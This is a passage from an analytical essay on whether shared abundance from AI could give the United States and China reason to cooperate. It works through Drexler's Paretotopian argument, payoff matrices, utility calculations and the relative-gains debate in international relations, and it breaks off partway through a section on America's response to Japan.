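# Shared gains from AI as an incentive for great-power cooperation

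## The hope of shared abundance and three reasons to doubt it

Great powers usually treat artificial intelligence (AI) as something to compete over, because they expect it to bring wealth and military strength to whoever leads. Some writers think the same expectation gives them a reason to cooperate. Wealth has diminishing returns. A thousand dollars can change a poor family's year but makes no difference to a billionaire. If AI multiplies the world's output many times over, a country with a fair share will be vastly better off than any country is now, and one that seizes almost everything will be only somewhat better off than that. Racing or fighting for the larger share risks the vast gain for the sake of the small one, which looks foolish. The engineer Eric Drexler made this case in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He imagined a thousandfold rise in resources and predicted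 that policies of fighting over the South China Sea would "just look absurd".

Economists now model growth from AI far faster than any in history, but disagree about how likely it is. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares five scenarios. At the historical trend of about 2% a year, the world economy doubles in roughly 34 years. At the 30% a year that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks possible by the end of the decade, it would double in under three. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects only a modest boost. Much of the disagreement concerns bottlenecks, which are tasks that AI does not speed up and that therefore slow everything else. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models on both sides, including one in which automating AI research produces explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

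*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) illustrates the rivalry between the United States and China with President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 call by a congressional commission for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but they fear that American racing could provoke it to start. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported a September agreement between the two governments to meet on the technology's "risks and benefits". Rendall and colleagues cite Drexler for the possibility that growth could largely end scarcity as a source of conflict, but add that the same growth could upset the balance of power.

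### Who gains, and how much

An actor's absolute gain from an arrangement is how much better off it is than it would be without the arrangement. Its relative gain is how much more or less it gains than a rival does. Suppose a joint AI project would leave state A 10 units richer and state B 100 units richer. Both make an absolute gain, so the project is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Drexler's word "Paretotopia" extends the idea to reachable futures in which nearly everyone is far better off than today and almost no one is worse off. In the example, however, A gains 90 units less than B, and *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) made worry about such gaps central to the case against easy optimism about cooperation.

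A formula from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the conflict exact. It sets a state's security payoff equal to its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient", written ψ:

U = (own capability) − ψ × (rival's capability)

With the two gains from the example in the formula, and wealth standing in for capability, State A values the project at 10 − 100ψ and refuses once ψ exceeds 0.1. Making both gains a thousand times larger changes the value to 10,000 − 100,000ψ, which turns negative at the same point. If the original total is divided equally, the value is 55 − 55ψ, which stays positive for any ψ below 1. For a state with these preferences, the decision depends on how the gains are split, not on how large they are.

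That result depends on the formula having no diminishing returns, so the last unit of capability counts as much as the first, whether it is the rival's or one's own. Drexler's argument requires diminishing returns. These are plausible for food, housing and medicine, but much less obviously so for military power, where a small edge may decide who can coerce whom. Much of the dispute over shared abundance stems from this difference.

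### Two games

No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used two simple games to analyze the consequences. In each game, two players either cooperate (here, hold back from racing) or defect (race). Each cell in the tables lists A's payoff first, and higher payoffs are better. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order follows Jervis.

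In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Jervis noted that this changes if the game is repeated indefinitely, because a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in a later one. If a race ended in one side's lasting dominance, there would be no later round in which to punish cheating.

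The stag hunt comes from a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any one can leave to chase a rabbit. Everyone prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit. Each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, but cooperating is risky if the other may defect.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
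| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change from the first table is that mutual restraint now gives each state 6. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both states holding back or both racing, and trust decides between them. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same. If the reward for mutual restraint rises from 6 to 12, a 12.5% chance is enough. If the reward stays at 6 but a state that holds back alone loses 10 instead of getting nothing, A needs to be about 92% sure that B will hold back. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the problem.

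So larger gains can turn a race into a game that rivals can win together, but only if the gains fall in the right cell of the payoff table. Multiplying every number in the first table by a thousand leaves the dilemma in place. Diminishing returns don't remove it either, because they narrow the gap between 5 and 3 without changing which is larger. Drexler's argument overcomes this by adding the danger of conflict. When winning everything is only slightly better than getting a share, even a modest chance of war makes trying to win everything a bad bet. This gives a state a reason to hold back if its rival does, but a much weaker one if the rival races, since the danger then exists either way.

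Researchers disagree about which game describes the competition between the United States and China. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call it a stag hunt, partly because many people can use the same AI model without using it up. That is a fair description of commercial software, but it does not fit a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, which by definition only one side can have. The analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts that such a lead is attainable, because Chinese laboratories follow American ones closely enough to reach the same capability soon after.

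Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that can produce either situation. The outcome depends mainly on how bad states think losing control of AI would be, and a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. An older article, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, warns that both games are usually inadequate models of international cooperation and that enforcing agreements is the harder problem. The tables are best used to see which payoff an argument relies on.

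### Pride, fear and broken promises

Sceptics often object that states care about relative gains, without saying which of three objections they mean. A state may value being ahead for its own sake, fear what a richer rival could do to it, or doubt that the rival will keep its promise to share. These objections are easy to confuse. For example, the formula above looks like a preference for being ahead, but the paper justifies it by the danger of domination. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) had already attributed the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face, whereas earlier work had attributed it to their preferences.

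Imagining a world police force that enforced every treaty and stopped every attack helps distinguish the objections. Such a force would reduce fear and make promises reliable, but it would not change any government's desire to be first.

Prestige of that kind has driven technological rivalry before. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work by the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart on the role of prestige in the US-Soviet space race, with possible parallels to AI. More wealth does little to reduce this rivalry, because two countries cannot both be ahead of each other, however rich they become. Drexler partly concedes this in a 2024 essay also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argues that abundance softens the contest for status to some degree, since large differences in wealth can coexist with high living standards for all, but that the value some actors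 place on power over others "remains problematic". Wealth might even sharpen the contest, because a country with every material comfort has little left to want except rank.

Even a state without such vanity can fear a rival's gains. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large also threatened every other state with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. With AI, the worry is that a rival will also use its gains in output to buy missiles, cyberweapons and better AI. Rendall and colleagues discuss the possibility that a superintelligent system could neutralise an adversary's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile launchers or building a leak-proof missile defence.

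The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that decoys, concealment and the impossibility of realistic testing would keep nuclear deterrence intact. If he is right, the loser of an AI race would be poorer than the winner but not defenceless, and a state that held back alone would lose far less than feared. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that even mistaken beliefs can destabilise relations, because a state that expects to lose its deterrent may strike first.

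Where fear is the obstacle, more wealth can therefore either help or hinder cooperation. Jervis observed that a starving hunter will chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, whereas well-fed hunters and resilient states can wait and see. Wealth can help in this way because a rich country can survive being cheated. But he added that a state which becomes safe by growing stronger than the rest also gains a base from which to exploit them. The effect depends on whether the new wealth goes into protection that threatens nobody. Drexler thinks it can, and calls truly defensive systems an "exit door" from arms races. In his 2024 essay, he asserts that such stability is possible but leaves the demonstration for further work, which is a large gap in the argument.

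The remaining objection concerns a commitment problem, which arises when an actor cannot bind itself now to keep a promise that it will later have the power and motive to break. Suppose the leader in AI promises its rival a third of the eventual wealth in return for restraint. The rival must hold back now, but the leader would share the wealth later, when it may be strong enough to ignore complaints. The problem remains even if the leader is sincere because, in Jervis's words, decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path".

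Abundance helps here, but only partly. The winner could give away a third of an enormous total and hardly miss it, so it has less motive to break its promise. But abundance doesn't reduce the winner's power to break the promise, and the AI that creates the wealth may well increase that power. Abundance helps most when the winner wants only comfort, and least when it also wants to keep its rival down, because payments to the rival would then finance a future challenge. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might itself enable countries to make binding commitments. States would need some such mechanism before the race ended, while the leader still had a reason to accept it.

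### The choice of cases

Nine cases test the hope, each involving a large joint gain between rivals. In some, the gain is offered, as in the American and Soviet-era proposals to share atomic energy, the pledges of AI developers, and current proposals between states. In others, the parties achieved it: France and Germany pooled their coal and steel, the Western allies traded with one another, and the United States and China built one of the largest trading relationships in history. The rest are models, including Drexler's own argument, theories of how rivals divide resources between production and arms, and experiments on AI races.

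The historical cases were selected for the size of the gain, which leaves out disputes in which there was little to share. They are therefore weak evidence of how much size alone matters. Models are better suited to that question because they can vary the size of the gain while holding everything else fixed. The cases are more useful for explaining why a large gain led some rivals to cooperate but not others. None of the historical gains came close to a thousandfold.

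## Drexler's argument from a thousandfold expansion

Drexler is best known for his books on molecular manufacturing, in which machines assemble products atom by atom, and he has long written about how cheap production might affect politics. In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he expected AI to automate nearly every human task, including the research that produces better AI, and so multiply what the world can make. He used the figure of a thousand as an illustration rather than deriving it from a forecast. The physical limits he had in mind, which include energy on the scale of the solar system, are far higher.

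He has since developed the idea more cautiously in essays for his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. His 2018 prediction was sweeping, but a later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, makes the smaller claim that abundance can "blunt incentives for existential gambles", although it cannot end competition.

### Dividing a larger total

If two states, A and B, each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but if A takes 90% of the new total, B ends up with less than a third of what it had. Growth of that size takes about twelve years at 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the usual pace of world growth. After a thousandfold expansion, A can take 90% and B will still be 200 times as rich as before. With A taking 90%, B breaks even at a fivefold expansion, when a tenth of the new total equals its original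 half.

Drexler measures these outcomes with logarithmic utility, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, however rich the owner is. He draws the results as curves and gives no figures. The table below gives values calculated with natural logarithms. These and the other calculations in this section are illustrations, not Drexler's own.

| Total resources | Gain from a fair half | Extra gain from taking 90% | Change for a state that gets 10% |
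|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.59 | −1.20 |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 0.59 | +5.30 |

The extra gain from taking 90% instead of 50% is the same in every row, because 90% is always 1.8 times 50% and the logarithm of 1.8 is 0.59. It shrinks only relative to the gain from a fair half, which grows with the expansion. The extra 0.59 is larger than the whole gain from a fair half in a 1.5-fold expansion, but less than a tenth of it in a thousandfold expansion. Drexler is therefore not strictly correct when he states, in a footnote to the *Framework*, that under logarithmic utility a greater share of the gains becomes less valuable as the gains expand.

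A state that could safely take 90% would still take it, so the argument depends on the danger that trying to do so would provoke conflict. As Drexler put it in the 2018 talk, "greed brings risk". A state's choice then depends on how much risk the larger share is worth.

### How much risk a larger share is worth

Suppose A can settle for half or bid for 90%, and a failed bid ruins it, leaving 1% of what it holds today. (The example leaves A with something because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a state with logarithmic utility would refuse any risk of losing everything, whether or not the world had grown richer.) The table gives the highest chance of ruin at which the bid is still worth making, under three assumptions about how A values resources.

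| How A values resources | No growth | 1.5-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 45% | 45% | 44% |
| Logarithmically | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| Up to a limit: x/(x + 0.5) | 23% | 18% | 0.04% |

In the last row, x is A's resources, measured so that the original total is 1. A state with this function is already halfway to complete satisfaction with the half of the total it holds today. More wealth always brings it closer to complete satisfaction, but no amount gets it all the way there.

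Under logarithmic utility, a thousandfold expansion only cuts the acceptable risk from 11% to 5%. A 5% chance of national ruin is alarming, but a confident government might persuade itself that its own risk was lower. Under the satiable function, the same expansion cuts the acceptable risk from 23% to about one chance in 2,200. For a state that values resources in proportion to their amount, growth barely changes the acceptable risk. Growth contributes to the reduction under the satiable function by giving A more to lose, but most of that reduction comes from the assumption that A will soon have enough.

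Drexler recognises the difficulty in a footnote to the 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He imagines a person who receives $100,000 a year and compares two choices, one between $100,000 and $200,000 and the other between $100 million and $200 million. The two differences are equal under logarithmic utility, yet most people would care far more about the first. The satiable function fits this intuition, because under it a doubling from A's present holdings adds more than 300 times as much utility as a doubling after the thousandfold expansion.

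But Drexler's own explanation is that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which someone views it. This leaves open how that value changes when the position does. A person who has grown used to $100 million may badly want a second $100 million. If states are like that, they have to agree on a division before the wealth arrives, while they can still see how little an extra share matters, and then keep to the agreement when they no longer see it that way. This brings back the commitment problem, because the winner may want more again as its power grows.

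Drexler also says that his argument depends on a single decision about the whole expansion, and that a series of small decisions would be different. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. In each doubling, a state that keeps a fair half gains 0.69 under logarithmic utility, and taking 90% instead would add another 0.59. A state that thinks only one doubling ahead would therefore gain nearly as much from taking the larger share as from the growth itself. Even at the 30% annual growth that Aschenbrenner thinks possible, a thousandfold expansion would take about 26 years, or more than six American presidential terms, so governments would have many chances to reopen the bargain. Drexler's argument is much stronger if growth is so fast, or so widely foreseen, that leaders consider the whole expansion when they decide.

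The premise that greed provokes conflict has a further difficulty, because abundance that leaves A with little reason to grab more also leaves B with little reason to resist. Suppose A has already claimed 90% of a thousandfold total, and B can either accept its 10% or fight for half at the risk of ruin. With the satiable function, B should fight only if the chance of ruin is below about 0.4%, since it is already 200 times richer and the rest hardly matters to it. With logarithmic utility, B should accept up to a 14% chance of ruin, which makes its resistance much more believable. The satiable function, which gives A the least reason to grab more, therefore also makes B less likely to resist. B might still fight from anger at the unfairness, or from fear of what A would do with 90% of the world's resources. These are probably the likelier reasons, but a model of resources leaves them out.

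### Whether states ever have enough

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the idea of satiation in 2013, when he reviewed Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that most economists had long ago stopped expecting people to be satisfied once they had "enough". He argued that countries with less energy, fewer raw materials or worse designs would still be relatively poor and would struggle to catch up. He also objected that Drexler assumed a sudden leap in production without arguing for one, and noted that income per person would stay higher only until population caught up.

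Overcoming Bias published Drexler's reply three weeks later. Drexler said his claim was about the "vital interests" of nations, and denied having said that people would be satisfied. He argued that a country has no vital interest in seizing resources that are no longer scarce, or in foreign markets once its living standards no longer depend on exports. Hanson accepted the correction but found it hard to imagine nations ceasing to care about resources while their citizens still cared greatly.

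Drexler's reply is better than Hanson allowed, because it does not depend on satiation. A country may want more oil and still have no reason to invade for it if it can make cheap fuel at home. That is a reason to expect fewer wars over mines, farmland and shipping routes, but not much reason to expect fewer over things a country cannot make, such as a particular territory or first place among the powers. Drexler concedes part of this in the 2024 essay. He thinks that competition for land and its resources lay behind the earliest wars, but that religion, ethnicity and grievance have since become causes in their own right, and that their effects would outlast scarcity.

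In the 2018 talk, Drexler's example about status was a world where billionaires build starships and the poor have "only" orbital spacecraft. This might reassure a billionaire who fears redistribution, but not a country in second place.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that once very rich people have met their ordinary needs, they will spend most of their additional wealth on the desires that are slowest to be satisfied. These could include funding altruistic projects, owning galaxies as collector's items, building ever more shrines to oneself, and having more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. The top row of the risk table applies to desires like these, so abundance gives almost no protection.

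Forethought offers some present-day evidence from billionaires, who hold about $16 trillion and would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. The rich evidently keep finding other uses for their money, which counts against rapid satiation. This is weak evidence about war, however, because billionaires who want more rarely risk ruin to get it.

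Yet the same essay gives a reason for optimism that Drexler's two-state diagram omits. Two groups that want different things can each get nearly all they want from a very unequal division. If one group would be content with a good society in the Milky Way and another wants to fill as much space as possible with happy beings, the first can keep our galaxy and the second can have the others. Such a bargain needs only one side to be easily satisfied. It fails when both sides have unlimited wants for the same thing, as two powers that each insist on primacy would. Forethought adds that timing matters, because people who bargain before they are rich may settle for modest goods that would no longer satisfy them afterwards.

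### The payoff matrix

*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) presents the choice facing great powers as a payoff matrix. Each power can cooperate, which for Drexler means pursuing defences that protect both sides, or seek domination through offensive superiority. He leaves out the familiar option of arming only to deter because he thinks nobody can calculate carefully enough under such uncertainty to stop there, so in practice deterrence becomes a pursuit of superiority.

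| Drexler's matrix | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The question marks are Drexler's and stand for an outcome that could be anything from triumph to ruin. The gap between 95 and 100 is small because he claims that a power that won everything would be only slightly better off than one with a fair share. The earlier examples help show how generous the 95 is. If A's present position scores 0 and 90% of a thousandfold total scores 100, a fair half scores 92 under logarithmic utility and 99.9 under the satiable function. With a 1.5-fold expansion, and 100 reset to mean 90% of that smaller total, a fair half scores only 41 under logarithmic utility.

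Drexler writes that states with mutual confidence, good information and rational judgment would choose cooperation. Taken literally, his payoffs imply the opposite, because they form a prisoner's dilemma. A power certain of its rival's restraint gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If the rival seeks domination, cooperating brings −100, and seeking domination too can hardly do worse. If mutual attempts at domination are worth 0 on average, trusting the rival reduces the advantage of seeking domination from 100 points to 5 but does not reverse it.

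A little danger is enough to change this. Suppose that a bid for domination against a cooperating rival has some chance, q, of ending in disaster for both, at −100 each. The bid is then worth:

100 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 100 − 200q

This falls below 95 once q exceeds 2.5%. Above that, cooperating is the best reply to cooperation, and the game becomes a stag hunt. In the next table, the chance of disaster is 10% and the value of mutual racing is 0.

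| With a 10% chance of disaster | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 80 |
| **A seeks domination** | 80, −100 | 0, 0 |

If a fair share were worth 41 instead of 95, as in the 1.5-fold example, and disaster were still worth −100, the chance of disaster would have to exceed about 30% before cooperation became the best reply to cooperation. With the very large expansion in Drexler's argument, a much smaller chance is enough.

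It does much less to solve the problem of trust. If p is the chance that B cooperates, A expects 95p − 100(1 − p) from cooperating and 80p from racing, so cooperating is better only when p is above about 87%. Few governments have ever been that sure of a rival on a matter of survival. Raising the chance of disaster from 10% to 25% lowers the requirement only to 69%. Making betrayal survivable lowers it further. If a power that cooperates alone loses 10 instead of 100, 40% confidence is enough, which is why Drexler emphasizes defensive weapons so heavily. The requirement also falls to 40% if A values mutual racing at −90 instead of 0.

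Drexler admits in a footnote that the gap between 95 and 100 reflects only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* represents rivalry with a coefficient, the fraction of the rival's payoff that is subtracted from one's own. Applying a coefficient of 0.1 to Drexler's payoffs makes mutual cooperation worth 85.5 to each power, successful domination 110, and shared disaster −90. Cooperation is then the best reply to cooperation only if the chance of disaster exceeds 12%, about five times the threshold without rivalry. With a coefficient of 0.5, the chance must exceed 51%, which removes most of the benefit that abundance brought.

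*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar game without assuming abundance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) It first gives a state a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 0 for restraint alone and 2 for mutual racing. It then lowers mutual racing to 1, because a race raises several independent risks of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate. Racing and restraint now tie at 3 if the rival holds back, but racing still yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would do better to race.

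The paper's answer is that when one state holds back, its rival becomes less likely to race. Here, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint is attractive mainly because racing is dangerous. Drexler differs in making the reward for restraint so large that less danger is needed to make restraint attractive.

### What uncertainty does to a race

To put the chance of disaster at or below 2.5%, a government would have to be at least 97.5% sure that its bid for domination would succeed. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) gives several reasons why no government can be that sure. Experts disagree even about what present AI can do. New methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, which makes any forecast based on chip counts unreliable. As AI speeds up its own development, researchers can try stranger ideas, so surprises should become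 more common.

Governments also don't know what their rivals know. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Even if a government knew everything about both sides' technology, it could not be sure how that technology would perform in battle. Tanks, machine guns and, more recently, small drones all surprised the armies that first used or faced them. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the leading country may lose its lead, because AI companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined state.

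These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can plan a safe victory. Drexler also concludes that a race, already dangerous while its result is uncertain, may become more so once the result is clear. A nuclear power that was sure it was losing might treat defeat as a threat to its existence and strike while it still could. He mentions nuclear explosions high above the sea off a rival's coast, whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that the reply would be no deadlier.

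Drexler gives less weight to another effect of uncertainty. The secrecy around laboratories that makes A unsure of winning a race, and so more inclined to cooperate, also makes it unsure that B is holding back, which is a reason to race. In the matrix with a 10% chance of disaster, if A thinks B is 60% likely to cooperate, cooperating is worth 17 to A and racing is worth 48. Drexler's remedy is "structured transparency", meaning inspection arrangements that reveal whether a rival is keeping an agreement without exposing its other secrets.

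Drexler thinks the long term is easier to predict than the next few years. Each capability depends on earlier ones, so he expects them in a rough order: highly secure software, then reliable verification, then enormous productive capacity, and finally defensive systems on an overwhelming scale. If he is right about the order, states will be able to mass-produce new weapons before they can all defend themselves. The promise of abundance would have to restrain them during that interval, when betrayal would do the most harm to the side that trusted the other.

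### Coercive cooperation

Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that states fail to cooperate because they wrongly believe cooperation is impossible. Officials rule it out because they don't think any technology could make both sides secure. Neither side will accept subordination, which rules out one-sided domination, so states race because they see no other option. Drexler finds it odd that people who expect superintelligent AI to be able to do almost anything assume it could not design a stable defence.

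This reply also suggests a better way to read the matrix. If each power notices the other's bid for domination in time and responds, neither reaches the cells worth 100 and −100. Each then chooses between 95 and a gamble, and a sensible government takes the 95. On that reading, Drexler is right that mutual confidence is enough, provided that it rests on an ability to detect and answer cheating. A sudden advance in software might give no warning, unlike a fleet, which other countries can see under construction for years before it sails.

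Drexler lists other obstacles besides misunderstanding. Armed forces and ministries exist to win contests, and officials fear that a rival will exploit any concession. He therefore proposes "coercive cooperation", in which one power presses another into an arrangement that benefits both. Suppose power A understands that both sides could be secure, while power B is still committed to superiority. A can use ordinary diplomatic leverage, point to the growing dangers of the race, and count on some of B's own analysts to agree. B may apply the same pressure to A.

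Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A country that promises to defend its own territory is giving a warning, because everyone expects it to do so anyway, while one that promises a nuclear strike if someone attacks its ally is making a threat, and an enemy may doubt that it would accept the consequences. A can credibly warn B that it will keep racing for as long as B does, since it would do so anyway, and this removes B's hope of racing alone. Forethought is also wary of threats, because carrying out a threat destroys value, and a few threats carried out could spoil much of what a rich future offers.

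Pressure for a fair arrangement looks very much like pressure for an unfair one. Drexler argues that if B rejects mutual security while understanding that it is feasible, the refusal is a sign of hostile intent and A may reasonably build up its forces. But A cannot see what B understands, and B may sincerely believe that the proposed defences won't work or that A designed the inspections for spying. A would then treat honest doubt as aggression and arm in response, which would confirm B's suspicions. A's offer would be more convincing if A accepted the same inspections first, though that would mean taking some of the risk that made cooperation difficult.

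In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler assumes that governments will keep competing for now and recommends preparing for a late "pivot" to cooperation. Analysts would study defensive systems and methods of verification, and experts from rival countries would discuss them unofficially. When the dangers became impossible to ignore, leaders would have plans ready, even though they had never asked for them. Both sides could then use the factories and skills built up in the arms race to produce defences, so neither would have to write off its investment.

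The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader, calls this "strategic judo" in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, published in his newsletter, Strange Cities. Drexler wants to arrange matters so that governments' own interests lead them towards good outcomes, rather than trying to push them there. Cotton-Barratt also lists what is missing, including realistic scenarios for the change and concrete steps towards a Paretotopian world.

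The plan requires very little of anyone today, but its weakness is timing. Drexler argues that nobody can be confident of winning an AI race "until late in the game—if at all", and he also expects the pivot to come late. By then, the uncertainty that made cooperation attractive may be gone. Once the powers discover who is winning, the leader has less reason to share than at any earlier point, and the loser has the strongest reason to strike.

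## Trade among allies and the debate over relative gains

Drexler's argument assumes that states judge an agreement mainly by their own gains. Around 1990, political scientists debated whether they do. Neoliberal institutionalists, such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, thought so. They saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation, and argued that international institutions could reduce it by monitoring members and making future benefits depend on present conduct. Realists replied that a state must also consider how much its partner gains, because the partner may one day use those gains against it. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the period, wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?"

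Much of this debate was about trade between allies. Grieco deliberately chose this subject as a "crucial experiment", a test of a theory where it is least likely to succeed. Realism should have trouble explaining trade between rich, allied democracies, so if relative gains mattered even there, they would presumably matter more between enemies. He suggested that neoliberals who wanted an equally hard test of their own theory should study military dealings between East and West.

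### Grieco's equation

Grieco expressed the realist view in a short equation:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from an agreement, W is its partner's gain, and k is a "sensitivity coefficient" that measures how much the state minds the gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about its absolute gain. Suppose an agreement gives state A 100 and state B 150. The agreement is then worth 100 − 50k to A, so A refuses it once k exceeds 2. The table shows how that threshold changes if B pays A part of its gain, or if both gains grow a thousandfold.

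| Agreement | A's gain | B's gain | A refuses once k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 100 | 150 | 2 |
| Both gains 1,000 times larger | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2 |
| B pays A 10 | 110 | 140 | 3.7 |
| B pays A 20 | 120 | 130 | 12 |
| B pays A 25 | 125 | 125 | No limit |

A side payment of 20 helps this agreement more than any amount of growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses a "rivalry coefficient", ψ, that gives the same result, because the two formulas rank agreements identically once rescaled. A k of 2 corresponds to a ψ of two-thirds. In these terms, Drexler hopes that k falls as states grow rich.

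Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to vary. He thought it would be higher towards an old adversary than an ally, and higher when security is at stake, when the state's power is declining, or when the gains convert easily into power. American officials who worry about Chinese AI could argue that all of these conditions apply. Grieco thought k would be low between close allies, but never zero.

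He also insisted that states are "defensive positionalists", which fear falling behind but do not necessarily want to get ahead. The equation does not quite fit this description, because if A gains more than B, the term in brackets becomes negative and A's utility rises above its own gain, as if A enjoyed being ahead. A strictly defensive state would count only the gaps that favour its partner. An equal division of the gains from AI would therefore satisfy two defensive states, but not two that each want to be ahead.

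### The Tokyo Round codes

Grieco carried out his main test in *Cooperation among Nations* (Grieco, 1990), a study of the Tokyo Round, the world trade negotiations of 1973 to 1979. Governments had already cut many tariffs, so these talks also covered non-tariff barriers, such as product standards and customs procedures that make importing difficult. The negotiators agreed on six codes of conduct. Grieco examined whether the United States and the European Community (EC) complied with the codes between 1980 and 1987, how they settled disputes, and whether they developed the rules further.

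The codes worked unevenly. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's argument, lists his ratings:

| Effectiveness | Codes |
|---|---|
| High | Customs valuation; import licensing; the part of the subsidies code on countervailing duties (tariffs that offset a foreign subsidy) |
| Intermediate | Technical standards; anti-dumping; government procurement |
| Low | The part of the subsidies code that restrained subsidies themselves |

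The conditions that neoliberals consider favourable to cooperation could not easily explain these differences. The same two powers met repeatedly, under similar committees and procedures, for every code. If those conditions were enough, all six codes should have worked about equally well. Grieco found that the EC's view of how each code divided the benefits matched the differences more closely. Cooperation was good where the Europeans were content with the division and poor where they thought the Americans would gain more.

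This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only six codes, and the same pattern could have a simpler cause. Restricting subsidies and opening government contracts to foreigners threatened firms that European governments wanted to protect, so the EC may have resisted those rules because they hurt it in absolute terms, regardless of their effect on the United States. It may also have been bargaining for better terms. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), an essay for politics students, follows the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner in arguing that whenever two parties divide something of fixed value, one can gain only what the other loses. Two people splitting a dollar will haggle over every cent even if neither cares how rich the other is. To show that the EC cared about relative gains, Grieco would need a case in which it gave up something it wanted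 to deny the Americans a larger gain.

His 1988 article mentions other cases that fit his theory. One is the failure of European monetary union in the 1970s, which some scholars attributed partly to worries in Britain, France, Ireland and Italy that West Germany was gaining too much. The European Monetary System that followed shared costs and benefits more evenly, and its members offered Italy and Ireland special subsidies to join. Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would finance Norwegian industry, which helped attract Norway to a proposed economic union. The governments offering the money evidently thought it worth paying to narrow the gap. But the recipients may simply have wanted the money rather than a smaller gap, and the equation is consistent with either motive.

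### America's response to Japan

In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Michael Mastanduno looked for relative-gains concerns in the strongest member of the Western alliance, asking whether the United States had become less tolerant of Japanese gains. For decades, it had let Japan grow rich under its protection, partly because it wanted a strong ally against the Soviet Union. By the late 1980s, Japan was a leading competitor in advanced technology and the Soviet threat was fading. Mastanduno compared three industries (aircraft, satellites and high-definition television) and looked separately at what officials argued and what the government finally did.

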